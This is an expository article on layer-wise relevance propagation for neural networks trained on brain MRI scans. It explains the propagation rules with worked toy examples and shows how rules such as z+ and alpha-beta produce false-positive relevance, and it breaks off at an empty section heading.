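# Layer-wise relevance propagation and its false positives on brain MRI

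## Relevance maps, brain MRI and what counts as a false positive

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a neural network's output. It takes the number that the network computes for one input, such as a brain scan, and divides that number among the parts of the input by working backward through the network's layers. Each part's share is its relevance, and the shares displayed as an image form a relevance map. Researchers who train networks on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the brain use these maps to find out which regions a network relied on when it classified a person as a patient or estimated a person's age. Several widely used versions of LRP also produce false positives, which are regions with high relevance that hold no information about what the network predicts.

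### Networks and attribution maps

Most neural networks for brain scans are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of numbers, its weights, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the image values underneath and adds the products. A function called ReLU then leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The result is the activation of one neuron, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs are close to the known answers for many examples.

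The last layer produces the output, which in classification is a score for a category, such as "Alzheimer's disease", and in regression is a quantity, such as age in years or the volume of a brain structure. In regression, an explanation has to account for the evidence that lowers the estimate as much as the evidence that raises it.

A trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can tell by reading them why a particular scan led to a particular output. An attribution map is meant to help explain this by assigning each position in the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. Methods define contribution differently. A gradient map shows how strongly the output would respond to a small change at each position. LRP divides the output among the input positions, so that their shares add up to it, at least roughly.

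Even a flawless map of this kind supports only the conclusion that the network's output depended on the hippocampus, but people tend to conclude from it that the hippocampus also has something to do with the disease.

*Harnessing spatial homogeneity of neuroimaging data* (2020) lists MRI studies that used LRP from 2017 onward. In some of them, the relevance maps overlapped with regions that clinicians already associated with the disease: the medial temporal lobe in Alzheimer's disease and the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, in multiple sclerosis.

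Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is the second most common attribution method in the field, a long way behind Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM takes the activations of the last convolutional layer, weights them by their effect on the output and enlarges the result to the size of the scan. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) tabulated the brain-imaging uses of attribution methods in two published reviews. Grad-CAM and its close relatives appear 23 times and LRP 5 times in the 2022 review, compared with 9 and 3 times in the 2023 review. The two reviews may well cover some of the same studies, so their counts should not be added.

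A newer count gives the same ranking. Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, searched the literature up to May 2026 and selected 32 studies, about half of them on MRI. The Grad-CAM family appears in 21 and LRP in 5, mainly in work on the brain: Alzheimer's disease, multiple sclerosis, Parkinson's disease and brain age. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) surveyed about 409 studies in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* and also name LRP among the predominant methods. By contrast, only 40 of the 213 studies in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* used any explanation method, and the review does not list LRP by name. The absolute numbers are therefore small, and any problem with LRP mainly affects research into neurodegeneration and ageing.

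Part of LRP's appeal for brain MRI is its resolution. Networks shrink the image as it passes through the layers, and Bhati and colleagues calculate how this affects Grad-CAM. After four halvings, a scan 128 voxels on a side is reduced to 8 on a side. Each point in the final layer then represents 4,096 voxels, or about 4 cubic centimetres at a typical scan resolution, which is roughly the size of an entire hippocampus. LRP works back through the network to give every voxel its own value, but this doesn't guarantee that the values are in the right places.

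### The scan as an input

A structural MRI scan is a three-dimensional grid of small cubes, or voxels, each with one brightness value. The brightness depends on the tissue and the scanner settings. On a T1-weighted scan, white matter (mostly nerve fibres) is bright, grey matter (where the cell bodies are) is darker, and cerebrospinal fluid is nearly black. A FLAIR scan also suppresses the signal from fluid, but its settings make damaged spots in the white matter appear bright.

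Before a network receives a scan, software usually changes it in three ways. Siegel and colleagues used a typical pipeline on scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study:

- Skull stripping removes everything that is not brain and leaves zeros in its place.
- Registration shifts, rotates and stretches the brain to fit a standard template, here one known as MNI152, so that a given grid position means roughly the same place in every person. At a resolution of 1 millimetre the template grid has 182 × 218 × 182 positions, about 7.2 million. The match is only rough, since a linear registration cannot line up the individual folds of two brains.
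- Intensity normalisation puts the brightness values on a common scale. For their T1-weighted scans they used a fixed mean of 232.55 and a fixed standard deviation of 414.41. With these constants an empty background voxel no longer has the value zero; it enters the network as about −0.56.

The lateral ventricles and the brain stem come up often in this literature. The lateral ventricles are fluid-filled chambers in the middle of the brain that grow as the tissue around them shrinks with age or disease. The brain stem connects the brain to the spinal cord. Both have strong edges where tissue meets dark fluid, and Siegel and colleagues put them in a separate "high-contrast" group.

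The other structures are harder to make out. The hippocampus, which is important for memory and shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, shades gradually into its surroundings. So do the putamen and caudate, two clusters of grey matter deep in the brain, except where one side of the caudate borders a ventricle. The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, has edges everywhere, but it is only two to four voxels thick, and its thickness usually differs by less than one voxel between two people.

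Most attribution methods were developed on photographs, which are a different kind of data from brain scans. A dog in a photograph is a separate object with an outline, made of parts that are made of simpler parts. Convolutional layers suit such images because, according to Rahman and colleagues, their design assumes that neighbouring points belong together and that features form a hierarchy. A brain scan has no separate objects in this sense, and every scan shows the same organ in the same position. A slight thinning or a few abnormally bright spots may be what distinguishes a patient.

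Distant parts of the brain also vary together, because head size, age and the scanner affect all of them. Siegel and colleagues searched the whole brain for voxels whose brightness correlated significantly, across people, with the volume of the left hippocampus. Only 11 percent of those voxels lay in or near the left hippocampus. The right hippocampus accounts for some of the rest, but a network that has to estimate this volume can find clues nearly anywhere. We can outline a dog in a photograph and measure how much of the relevance falls inside, but on a scan, relevance outside the expected region might be a mistake or might correctly show what the network does.

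### Three reasons for relevance in an unexpected place

A **method error** occurs when the map is wrong about the network. Suppose a network estimates the brightness of the putamen, and no change to the brain stem alters its output. High relevance in the brain stem would then be a method error. LRP offers no general protection against this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, points out that under certain propagation rules (the formulas that pass relevance from one layer back to the one before it), an input can receive relevance even though the output does not depend on it. This can happen when two paths carry the signal from the brain stem with opposite signs and cancel out, but the rule counts only one of them.

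Suppose the scanner makes some scans brighter overall than others. The measured brightness of the putamen is then x₁ = s + d, where s is the true brightness and d is the scanner's offset. Another patch of the brain reflects only the offset, so x₂ = d. The best estimate of s is x₁ − x₂. If s is 3 and d is 2, the network computes 5 − 2 = 3. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses these two equations as its simplest case. The second patch is a **suppressor**, which means it has no connection with s on its own, but the network would estimate s less accurately without it. Relevance on that patch correctly shows that the network uses it, but is not evidence that the patch and the putamen are biologically linked.

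A **shortcut** is a feature that predicts the label in a data set for reasons unrelated to the disease. Suppose a hospital scans most of its patients on one machine and most of its healthy volunteers on another, and one machine leaves a faint trace near the edge of the brain. If the network learns to classify by that trace, a good map should show high relevance there. A proxy is similar. Siegel and colleagues give the example of a network that is supposed to estimate the volume of the hippocampus but instead uses the size of the ventricles, which are larger and easier to detect. Ventricle size is biologically linked to hippocampal volume, but a correct map would still highlight a region the reader may not expect.

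| Reason | Does the region carry information about the target in this data set? | Does the output depend on the region? |
|---|---|---|
| Method error | No | No |
| Suppressor | Not on its own | Yes |
| Shortcut or proxy | Yes | Yes |

Under the definition at the start, method errors and suppressors both produce false positives, and shortcuts do not. Not everyone agrees about suppressors. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, cite with approval the view that a feature is important only if it has a statistical association with the target, which makes relevance on a suppressor a fault in the explanation. Siegel and colleagues instead treat suppressors as a general difficulty of machine learning that even a faithful method will run into. The disagreement is about what the map is for, since someone debugging a network wants to know about the suppressor, while someone looking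 for signs of disease in the brain would be better off without it.

### Why looking at the map does not settle it

Each column of the table needs a separate test. Finding out whether the output depends on a region requires changing the region and running the network again. Finding out whether the region carries information about the target requires checking for an association between the two across many people. A relevance map is a set of numbers for one scan and contains the result of neither test. A bright brain stem looks the same on the map whichever row of the table it belongs to.

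In an experiment on 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, Clark and colleagues showed how badly inspection can fail. They made three versions of the collection. In the first, a translucent watermark partly covered 80 percent of the dog pictures and 20 percent of the cat pictures, which made it a shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the class and could at most act as a suppressor. The third had no watermarks. They trained networks on each version and used five attribution methods, including two variants of LRP, to compute maps for test images with and without the watermark.

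The networks learned different things. Those trained with the shortcut scored 0.92 on similar test images (on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but fell to 0.79 once the watermark stopped being informative. Those trained on the balanced version scored about 0.89 either way. The maps hardly reflected this difference. All five methods highlighted the watermark in all three cases. Whether the test image had a watermark accounted for more than 45 percent of the variation in the importance given to the marked area, while whether the watermark had been informative during training accounted for at most 3 percent.

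The experiment used photographs rather than brain MRI, and it does not isolate method error. Even the networks that had never seen a watermark did somewhat worse when one appeared, falling from 0.90 to 0.85 in the least favourable test, so their output depended on it to some degree. Still, the result strongly suggests that a person cannot tell a shortcut from an uninformative feature by eye.

Almost any relevance map of a brain scan can be given a sensible anatomical reading. Siegel and colleagues trained a network to estimate age from FLAIR scans and compared its maps for 142 people with multiple sclerosis and matched healthy controls. With LRP, the area around the ventricles had more relevance in the patients. With SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the scan, it had less. Multiple sclerosis enlarges the ventricles, so the LRP result makes sense if the network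 wrongly treats the enlargement as a sign of ageing. The SmoothGrad result also makes sense if the network has learned to give less weight to enlargement caused by disease. These explanations contradict each other, but either would have seemed reasonable in a paper that used only one method.

Of the 32 studies that Bhati and colleagues reviewed, only 4 measured the quality of their maps with a metric made for the purpose. The other 28 relied mainly on visual inspection or on comparison with known anatomy and expert opinion, or reported no separate evaluation of the maps.

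## How layer-wise relevance propagation divides an output among the input voxels

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP as a set of constraints on how relevance may flow backward through a network. Many formulas satisfy these constraints, and the paper left the choice of formula to the user. "LRP" in the methods section of a brain-imaging paper can therefore refer to quite different computations. Even for the same network and scan, one computation can indicate that a voxel raised the output while another indicates that it lowered it.

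### Contributions and conservation

Take a neuron i in one layer and a neuron j in the next. When the network processes a scan, neuron i has the activation aᵢ and its connection to j has the weight wᵢⱼ. The contribution of i to j is the product:

zᵢⱼ = aᵢ · wᵢⱼ

In the first layer, aᵢ is the voxel's value. Neuron j sums the contributions zᵢⱼ and adds a constant bⱼ, its bias, to get zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ. ReLU then sets the activation to aⱼ = max(0, zⱼ).

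LRP goes through the same connections in the opposite direction. Suppose neuron j already has the relevance Rⱼ. A propagation rule determines the share Rᵢ←ⱼ that goes from j to i, and the relevance of i is the sum of the shares it gets from all the neurons it feeds:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ

The main constraint is conservation. The shares that leave a neuron have to add up to the relevance it had:

Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ

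If this holds for every neuron, each layer has the same total relevance, and the voxels' relevance adds up to the network's output f(x). Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this conservation to an electrical circuit, where the current entering a junction equals the current leaving it.

Conservation fixes the total relevance but not how it is divided among the inputs. Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −3, the output is 1. Dividing that output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution gives shares of 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7. These add up to 1, but the input that lowered the output by 3 receives as much positive relevance as the one that raised it by 3. Bach and colleagues considered this division unrealistic for most classification problems, although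 it satisfies conservation. A paper's statement that its relevance maps add up to the output is therefore no evidence that the relevance is in the right place.

### The backward pass, step by step

A very small network is enough to show the procedure. It has three voxels with the values 2, 2 and 1, and three hidden neurons, A, B and C:

- A = 1 × voxel 1 + 2 × voxel 2 = 6
- B = 1 × voxel 3 = 1
- C = 0.5 × voxel 2 + 2 × voxel 3 = 3

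The network has no biases, and its output is 0.5 × A + 1 × B − 1 × C. A, B and C contribute 3, 1 and −3, so the output is 1. The simplest LRP rule divides relevance in proportion to the contributions.

1. Run the network forward on the scan and store all activations.
2. Set the relevance of the output neuron to the output, here 1. In a classifier this is normally the score before the network converts it into a probability.
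3. Divide this relevance among the hidden neurons. A gets 3, B gets 1 and C gets −3.
4. Divide the relevance of each hidden neuron among the voxels. Voxel 1 supplied 2 of A's 6 units and voxel 2 supplied 4, so A's relevance of 3 splits into 1 and 2. B passes its whole relevance of 1 to voxel 3. C had 1 unit from voxel 2 and 2 units from voxel 3, so its −3 splits into −1 and −2.
5. Add up what each voxel has received. Voxel 1 has 1, voxel 2 has 2 − 1 = 1, and voxel 3 has 1 − 2 = −1. The total is 1, the same as the output.

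Layer-wise relevance propagation repeats step 4 once per layer of a deep network. This takes little computation because, as *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) notes, the whole map requires one forward and one backward pass.

Some layers have no weights. Max-pooling, for instance, keeps only the largest activation in a small neighbourhood. Bach and colleagues give all the relevance to the neuron with that activation. Montavon, Samek and Müller prefer to share it among the neurons in the neighbourhood in proportion to their activations, so that the map changes smoothly when a different neuron becomes the most active.

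In regression, the starting value in step 2 depends on how the prediction targets are scaled. Siegel and colleagues rescaled theirs so that the average person has the value zero. An output of zero then means, for example, an average hippocampus rather than a missing one. LRP therefore divides the person's estimated distance from the average among the voxels. When the output is zero, conservation requires the relevance to add up to zero, so either the map is empty or its positive and negative parts cancel.

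### The basic rule and input × gradient

The rule in the example above is LRP-0:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Under LRP-0, an input whose contribution is opposite in sign to the neuron's sum gets relevance opposite in sign to the neuron's own. In a standard ReLU network, the resulting map is identical to input × gradient, which multiplies each voxel's value by the derivative of the output with respect to that value. The proof works backward from the output, one layer at a time.

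Suppose that in some layer every neuron's relevance equals its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ. This is certainly true at the output, where the activation is f and its derivative with respect to itself is 1. Now use LRP-0 to pass the relevance down one layer. For an active ReLU neuron aⱼ equals zⱼ, so the zⱼ in the denominator cancels the aⱼ in the relevance. An inactive neuron has zero activation and zero relevance, and drops out. What remains is

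Rᵢ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ

with the sum running over the active neurons only. By the chain rule, this sum is the derivative of the output with respect to aᵢ. The lower layer therefore has the same form as the upper one, and repeating the step down to the voxels gives Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

In the small network, increasing voxel 3 raises the output through B at a rate of 1 and lowers it through C at a rate of 2, so the derivative is −1. Multiplying this by the voxel's value of 1 gives −1, the same relevance as before.

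Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, prove that the most basic form of LRP is equivalent to input × gradient for networks made of ReLU and max-pooling neurons. The equivalence does not hold in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer image classifier whose hidden values can be negative. The brain MRI networks in this literature mostly use ReLU, and for those that do, computing input × gradient is in effect running basic LRP.

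A voxel with the value zero therefore always has zero relevance under LRP-0. The empty background around the brain can still receive relevance if intensity normalisation has made its values nonzero, as in Siegel and colleagues' pipeline.

### Where relevance gets lost

Biases break conservation. Give the output neuron in the example a bias of 1, so that its output rises from 1 to 2. LRP-0 still gives A, B and C relevance of 3, 1 and −3, which adds up to 1. The other half of the output belongs to the bias, and no voxel gets it. Bach and colleagues express this as

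Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · (1 − bⱼ / zⱼ)

A negative bias has the reverse effect. With a bias of −0.5 the output is 0.5, but the shares still add up to 1, so the inputs receive 0.5 more units of relevance than the output had. One can spread the difference over the inputs, but this only restores the total, and there is no particular reason to think it gives the right value for any one voxel.

A second problem is division by small numbers. Suppose a neuron's contributions are 3, 1 and −3.9, so that they almost cancel and leave 0.1. If relevance of 1 arrives at this neuron, LRP-0 turns it into 30, 10 and −39. The epsilon rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero:

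Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

Here ε is a positive number that the user picks. With ε = 1, the same neuron passes on about 2.7, 0.9 and −3.5. These shares add up to only 0.09 because the stabiliser absorbs the rest. The rule multiplies every LRP-0 share by |zⱼ| / (|zⱼ| + ε), which is close to 1 for strongly activated neurons and close to 0 for weak ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* links the epsilon rule to input × gradient in ReLU networks without biases, but the two are exactly equal only in the limit as ε goes to zero.

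Bach and colleagues compared ε = 0.01 with ε = 100 on photographs. The small value gave the most finely detailed maps with the most negative relevance, and the large value gave coarser, more positive ones. They suggest that neurons whose contributions nearly cancel produce much of the negative relevance, and a large ε suppresses these neurons. They describe the argument as qualitative and say they checked it on a small number of images.

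### Rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently

The alpha-beta rule handles the two kinds of contribution separately. Write zᵢⱼ⁺ for a contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and zᵢⱼ⁻ for a contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise. Then

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

Bach and colleagues wrote the condition as α + β = 1 and used negative values of β, which is equivalent. Each denominator now contains terms of only one sign, so it can't approach zero through the cancellation of positive and negative contributions. The user also controls how much negative evidence enters the map.

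The usual setting is α = 2 and β = 1. Every neuron with contributions of both signs then passes on two units of positive relevance for each unit of negative relevance, regardless of the size of the contributions. For example, a neuron with contributions of 100 and −1 and a neuron with contributions of 100 and −99 both divide a relevance of 1 into 2 and −1. The rule therefore preserves the sign of inhibitory evidence but ignores its weight relative to the excitatory evidence. If a neuron has no negative contributions, the second fraction is zero divided by zero. Programs add a small stabilising term to avoid an error, which makes the fraction zero, so the neuron passes on twice the relevance it had.

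With α = 1 and β = 0, only the positive part remains. This is the positive-only rule, z+:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁺ · Rⱼ

The z+ rule has no parameter to set, and it never produces shares larger than the relevance that arrived. Its theoretical support comes from deep Taylor decomposition. Montavon, Samek and Müller treat a neuron's relevance as a function of the activations below it, find a nearby point where this function is zero, and approximate the function linearly from there. For a ReLU neuron, the terms of the approximation are the z+ shares. The derivation requires the bias to be zero or negative and the relevance to equal the activation times a positive constant. In the lower layers this factor is only approximately constant, so the derivation justifies the rule for well-behaved networks but doesn't prove it in general.

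The gamma rule, which Montavon and colleagues introduced in 2019, lies between LRP-0 and z+. It boosts positive contributions by a factor of 1 + γ and leaves negative ones as they are:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ + γ · zᵢⱼ⁺) / Σᵢ (zᵢⱼ + γ · zᵢⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

With γ = 0 this is LRP-0, and as γ grows it approaches z+. (The formula assumes non-negative activations and leaves out biases.)

The flat rule does away with contributions altogether. If n inputs feed a neuron, each of them gets the same share:

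Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ / n

Researchers use the flat rule only at the input end of the network, where it evens out the fine pattern that the first filters would otherwise imprint on the map. Under this rule, a voxel's value doesn't affect its share of the relevance. A filter measuring 7 × 7 × 7 voxels, for instance, would spread each neuron's relevance evenly over 343 voxels, including any that had no effect on the neuron because their weight or value was zero. Neighbouring filters overlap, so the map looks slightly blurred.

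Here is how each rule divides a relevance of 1 at the output neuron of the small network, whose contributions are 3, 1 and −3:

| Rule | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Epsilon (ε = 0.25) | 2.4 | 0.8 | −2.4 | 0.8 |
| Gamma (γ = 0.25) | 1.875 | 0.625 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Positive-only (z+) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
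| Flat | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

All of these are legitimate versions of LRP, but the relevance they give C, which lowered the output by 3, ranges from −3 to +0.33. The voxels' relevances therefore differ too. LRP-0 gave the three voxels 1, 1 and −1, but using z+ in both layers gives them 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so voxel 3 appears to support an output that it actually reduced.

### Combining rules by layer

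LRP-0 has the most direct mathematical meaning of the rules, but it gives noisy maps in deep networks. Gibaru and Nyiri measured its instability on VGG-16, a classifier for photographs, by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the input. The LRP-0 map changed by 1.5 percent, while the maps from the other rules changed by 0.06 to 0.11 percent.

The usual remedy is to apply different rules at different depths. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), which tested LRP on networks for geoscience, describes the version that Kohlbrenner and colleagues proposed in 2020. It uses LRP-0 in the fully connected layers at the top, where each neuron connects to every neuron in the layer below, and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. This is meant to combine the strengths of the two rules and limit their weaknesses. Other researchers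 use the epsilon rule at the top, and some add the flat rule at the bottom.

Siegel and colleagues tested four such rule sets on brain MRI. They took them from Zennit, a software library by researchers close to the original LRP group, and kept its default parameters:

| Rule set | First layer | Middle layers | Last, fully connected layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpsilonPlus | z+ | z+ | epsilon |
| EpsilonPlusFlat | flat | z+ | epsilon |
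| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | alpha-beta (2, 1) | alpha-beta (2, 1) | epsilon |
| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | flat | alpha-beta (2, 1) | epsilon |

The epsilon rule applies to only one layer, despite its prominence in the names. The network was a ResNet-50, which has 50 layers with weights along its main path, and only the last is fully connected. The layers below it use z+ or alpha-beta, except that two of the sets use the flat rule in the first layer. EpsilonPlus is therefore very close to using z+ everywhere, a method also called Excitation Backprop.

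The one epsilon layer can still give negative relevance to features that lowered the output, and z+ then carries this relevance further down along positive contributions, so an EpsilonPlus map can contain negative values. If ε is tiny, EpsilonPlus gives the voxels in the small network almost exactly 1, 1 and −1, the same as LRP-0, because the only negative contribution there is in the last layer. A real network has negative contributions at every depth, and z+ drops all of those below the last layer, which matters a good deal for regression.

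The first-layer choice is somewhat odd in two of the sets. Montavon, Samek and Müller recommend z+ for hidden layers, where activations cannot be negative, and give separate rules for the input. For inputs that can take any real value, which includes a normalised scan, their rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = wᵢⱼ² / Σᵢ wᵢⱼ² · Rⱼ

Like the flat rule, this makes a voxel's share independent of its value. EpsilonPlus and EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 instead use the same rule in the first layer as in the middle ones. A negative voxel value and a negative weight can then also produce a positive contribution, so dark voxels and background can receive relevance just as bright tissue can.

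### Canonisation

A propagation rule uses a layer's weights, but the same calculation can often be written as layers in more than one way. This is a problem for batch normalisation, a step that keeps activations in a convenient range during training. After training, it is a fixed multiplication and shift that replaces zⱼ with g · (zⱼ − m) / s + h, where m and s are a mean and a standard deviation from the training data, and g and h are learned numbers.

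Suppose a convolutional neuron with no bias receives the contributions 3, 1 and −3, and batch normalisation then multiplies their sum by −1 and adds 2. The sum and the normalised output are both 1. If LRP skips the normalisation in the backward pass, the z+ rule assigns the inputs relevances of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. However, multiplying by −1 reverses the sign of every contribution, so the two steps together are equivalent to a single neuron with contributions of −3, −1 and 3 and a bias of 2. For this neuron, z+ assigns 0, 0 and 1. The network computes the same function either way, but no input receives relevance in both maps.

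Canonisation solves this problem by rewriting the network before LRP starts. *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (2024) describes the procedure as merging batch normalisation into the adjacent linear layers. The merged neuron has the weights g · wᵢⱼ / s and the bias g · (bⱼ − m) / s + h. Its output is unchanged, and the propagation rule now applies to the effective weights between one activation and the next.

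Residual networks such as ResNet-50 depend on this more than most because they have batch normalisation after every convolution. They also have skip connections, which carry the input of a block of layers around the block and add it to the block's output. LRP has to divide relevance at each of these additions too, so Zennit's procedure for residual networks turns every addition into a separate layer, allowing each branch to get relevance according to what it added.

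The merged bias can be positive, but the derivation of z+ from deep Taylor decomposition requires it to be zero or negative. The derivation also assumes positive relevance, but the epsilon layer at the top can pass down negative relevance. In a canonised ResNet-50, z+ is therefore a rule of thumb that has worked elsewhere, and only experiments can justify using it.

### How researchers chose the rules

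Those experiments used photographs, and researchers at first judged the maps largely by how they looked. Bach and colleagues showed maps for a rooster, a tabby cat and an espresso cup under three settings (ε = 0.01, ε = 100, and alpha-beta with 2 and 1) and discussed which parts of the objects stood out. They also checked that LRP did more than trace edges, and found that a heavily patterned wallpaper behind a table lamp received little relevance. They admitted that it was unclear how to judge a map other than by eye.

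The paper that introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) proposed one measurement for testing the maps, called pixel-flipping. It changes the pixels with the highest relevance first and records how fast the score for the predicted class falls. On handwritten digits, the score fell much faster than it did when pixels with relevance near zero were flipped. This is decent evidence that the maps, made with LRP-0 in this case, reflected what the network used.

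From the same experiment, Bach and colleagues concluded that comparing a map with the outline of an object is not always a good way to measure the map's quality, and they deliberately avoided it. Some of the most relevant pixels for the digit 3 were blank ones on its left side, because ink there would turn the 3 into an 8. Flipping those pixels lowered the score for 3, so their relevance was correct even though they were outside the digit.

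*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* still relied heavily on appearance in its advice. It recommended z+ as the default for hidden layers, and alpha-beta with 2 and 1 for users who found the maps too diffuse or needed negative relevance. If neither looked satisfactory, users could try other rules and choose among them with pixel-flipping. For maps with "unaesthetic features", it suggested averaging the maps of several slightly shifted copies of the image. The best setting also varied with the network, and alpha-beta with 2 and 1 worked well on CaffeNet, while z+ was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

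Researchers next combined rules into sets. According to Siegel and colleagues, Montavon and colleagues (2019) compared LRP-0 with combined rules on photographs and found that LRP-0 gave noisy maps, while the combinations gave sparse maps with clear object edges. Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020), in *Towards best practice in explaining neural network decisions with LRP*, provided quantitative support for the combinations, using object masks as an approximate ground truth. Pahde and colleagues (2022) also used such masks in *Optimizing explanations by network canonization and hyperparameter search*. By then, the field had adopted this kind of test, which the 2015 paper had warned about.

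Scoring a rule by whether relevance falls inside an object's outline is a reasonable compromise for a classifier of photographs, since the animal is usually the reason for the label "cat". But a rule can also score well by favouring compact shapes with clear borders, whatever the network relied on. Siegel and colleagues suspect that tuning rules this way introduced a bias toward sharp edges, which may explain LRP's poor results on MRI, where many structures have no sharp border.

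The rule sets spread to other kinds of data largely by convention. For microscope images of tissue, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applied the epsilon rule with ε = 1 to the fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers. *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* states that there is no best practice for networks that detect objects, and follows the general principles for classifiers. Siegel and colleagues chose their four sets because such combinations count as best practice, so their test fairly reflects how people use LRP.

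### New rules in 2025 and 2026

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed a rule that has no parameters and never divides by values close to zero. In exchange, it satisfies conservation only up to a constant factor, so the map shows relative importance and its total no longer equals the output. On photographs, the rule concentrated relevance more on the object and spread it less around the borders than earlier rules did. They also found that negative contributions matter for the network's decision and help to locate the object, which is a reason not to discard them even on photographs.

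The same two researchers have since given the older rules a common mathematical basis in a 2026 paper that treats LRP as an optimisation problem. The solution is the backward flow of relevance that satisfies conservation and is closest to a chosen reference flow. Using the signed contributions as the reference gives LRP-0, and other references give z+ and alpha-beta, so choosing a rule means explicitly choosing a reference. This fits the recommendation in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that studies report their conservation rule along with the map, since the map has a definite meaning only relative to that rule.

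Gibaru and Nyiri also let the balance between positive and negative contributions vary from neuron to neuron. In one version, positive contributions get a weight α, the neuron's activation divided by the largest activation in its layer, and negative contributions get 1 − α. A strongly active neuron then passes most of its relevance to the inputs that raised its activation, and a weakly active one passes most of it to the inputs that lowered it. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, this version had the highest faithfulness score of all the rules they tested, whereas z+ lost part of the output. These tests again used classifiers of photographs, so it is unknown whether such weights would reduce false positives in a network that estimates the volume of a brain structure.

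## What happens when negative contributions are dropped

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how a propagation rule can give relevance to an input that the output does not depend on. Call the inputs t, for the target structure, and v, for a ventricle. The hidden neurons are

a = ReLU(t + v)

b = ReLU(v)

and the output is y = a − b. As long as neither input is negative, ReLU changes nothing and y = (t + v) − v = t. A change to v moves a and b by the same amount, so the output stays where it was. Any relevance on v is therefore a method error.

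### An input that cancels out

Let t be 1 and v be 3. Then a is 4, b is 3 and the output is 1.

Under LRP-0, the output neuron passes 4 units of relevance to a and −3 to b. Neuron a got a quarter of its value from t and three quarters from v, so it passes 1 to t and 3 to v. Neuron b passes its −3 to v. The two amounts on v cancel, which correctly leaves 1 on t and 0 on v.

The z+ rule drops b because b lowered the output. All the relevance goes to a, which passes 0.25 to t and 0.75 to v, so the ventricle now has three times the relevance of the target.

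The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 keeps b but gives it the wrong weight. The output neuron passes 2 to a and −1 to b, whereas their contributions were 4 and −3. Neither a nor b has negative contributions of its own, so with the usual software both pass on twice the relevance they received. As a result, t and v get 1 each, which adds up to 2 although the output is 1. Setting β to zero in such neurons corrects the total and gives t and v 0.5 each, but v still has half of the relevance.

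The table uses this repaired version, and also shows what happens when the ventricle input grows to 9. The output is 1 throughout.

| Rule | t and v when v = 3 | t and v when v = 9 | Share on v when v = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0% |
| Gamma (γ = 0.25) | 0.63 and 0.38 | 0.36 and 0.64 | 64% |
| Alpha-beta (2, 1) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 80% |
| Positive-only (z+) | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 90% |

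Under z+, v receives a share v / (t + v) of the relevance, so the relevance depends on the size of the input values, regardless of their effect. Alpha-beta is right only when v equals t. When v is less than t, it gives v negative relevance, as if the ventricle had lowered the output.

As in the earlier three-voxel network, an epsilon rule in the last layer would avoid the error here. But if the network computes the difference one layer earlier, as c = ReLU(a − b), and the output just copies c, the epsilon rule assigns practically all the relevance to c. The z+ rule then redistributes it through the earlier layers, and v again receives 75 percent.

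The weights in this example are made up, so its percentages illustrate a mechanism and aren't measurements from a trained MRI network. In a trained network, some cancellations will be partial and others may be absent.

### The principle that LRP-0 respects and z+ breaks

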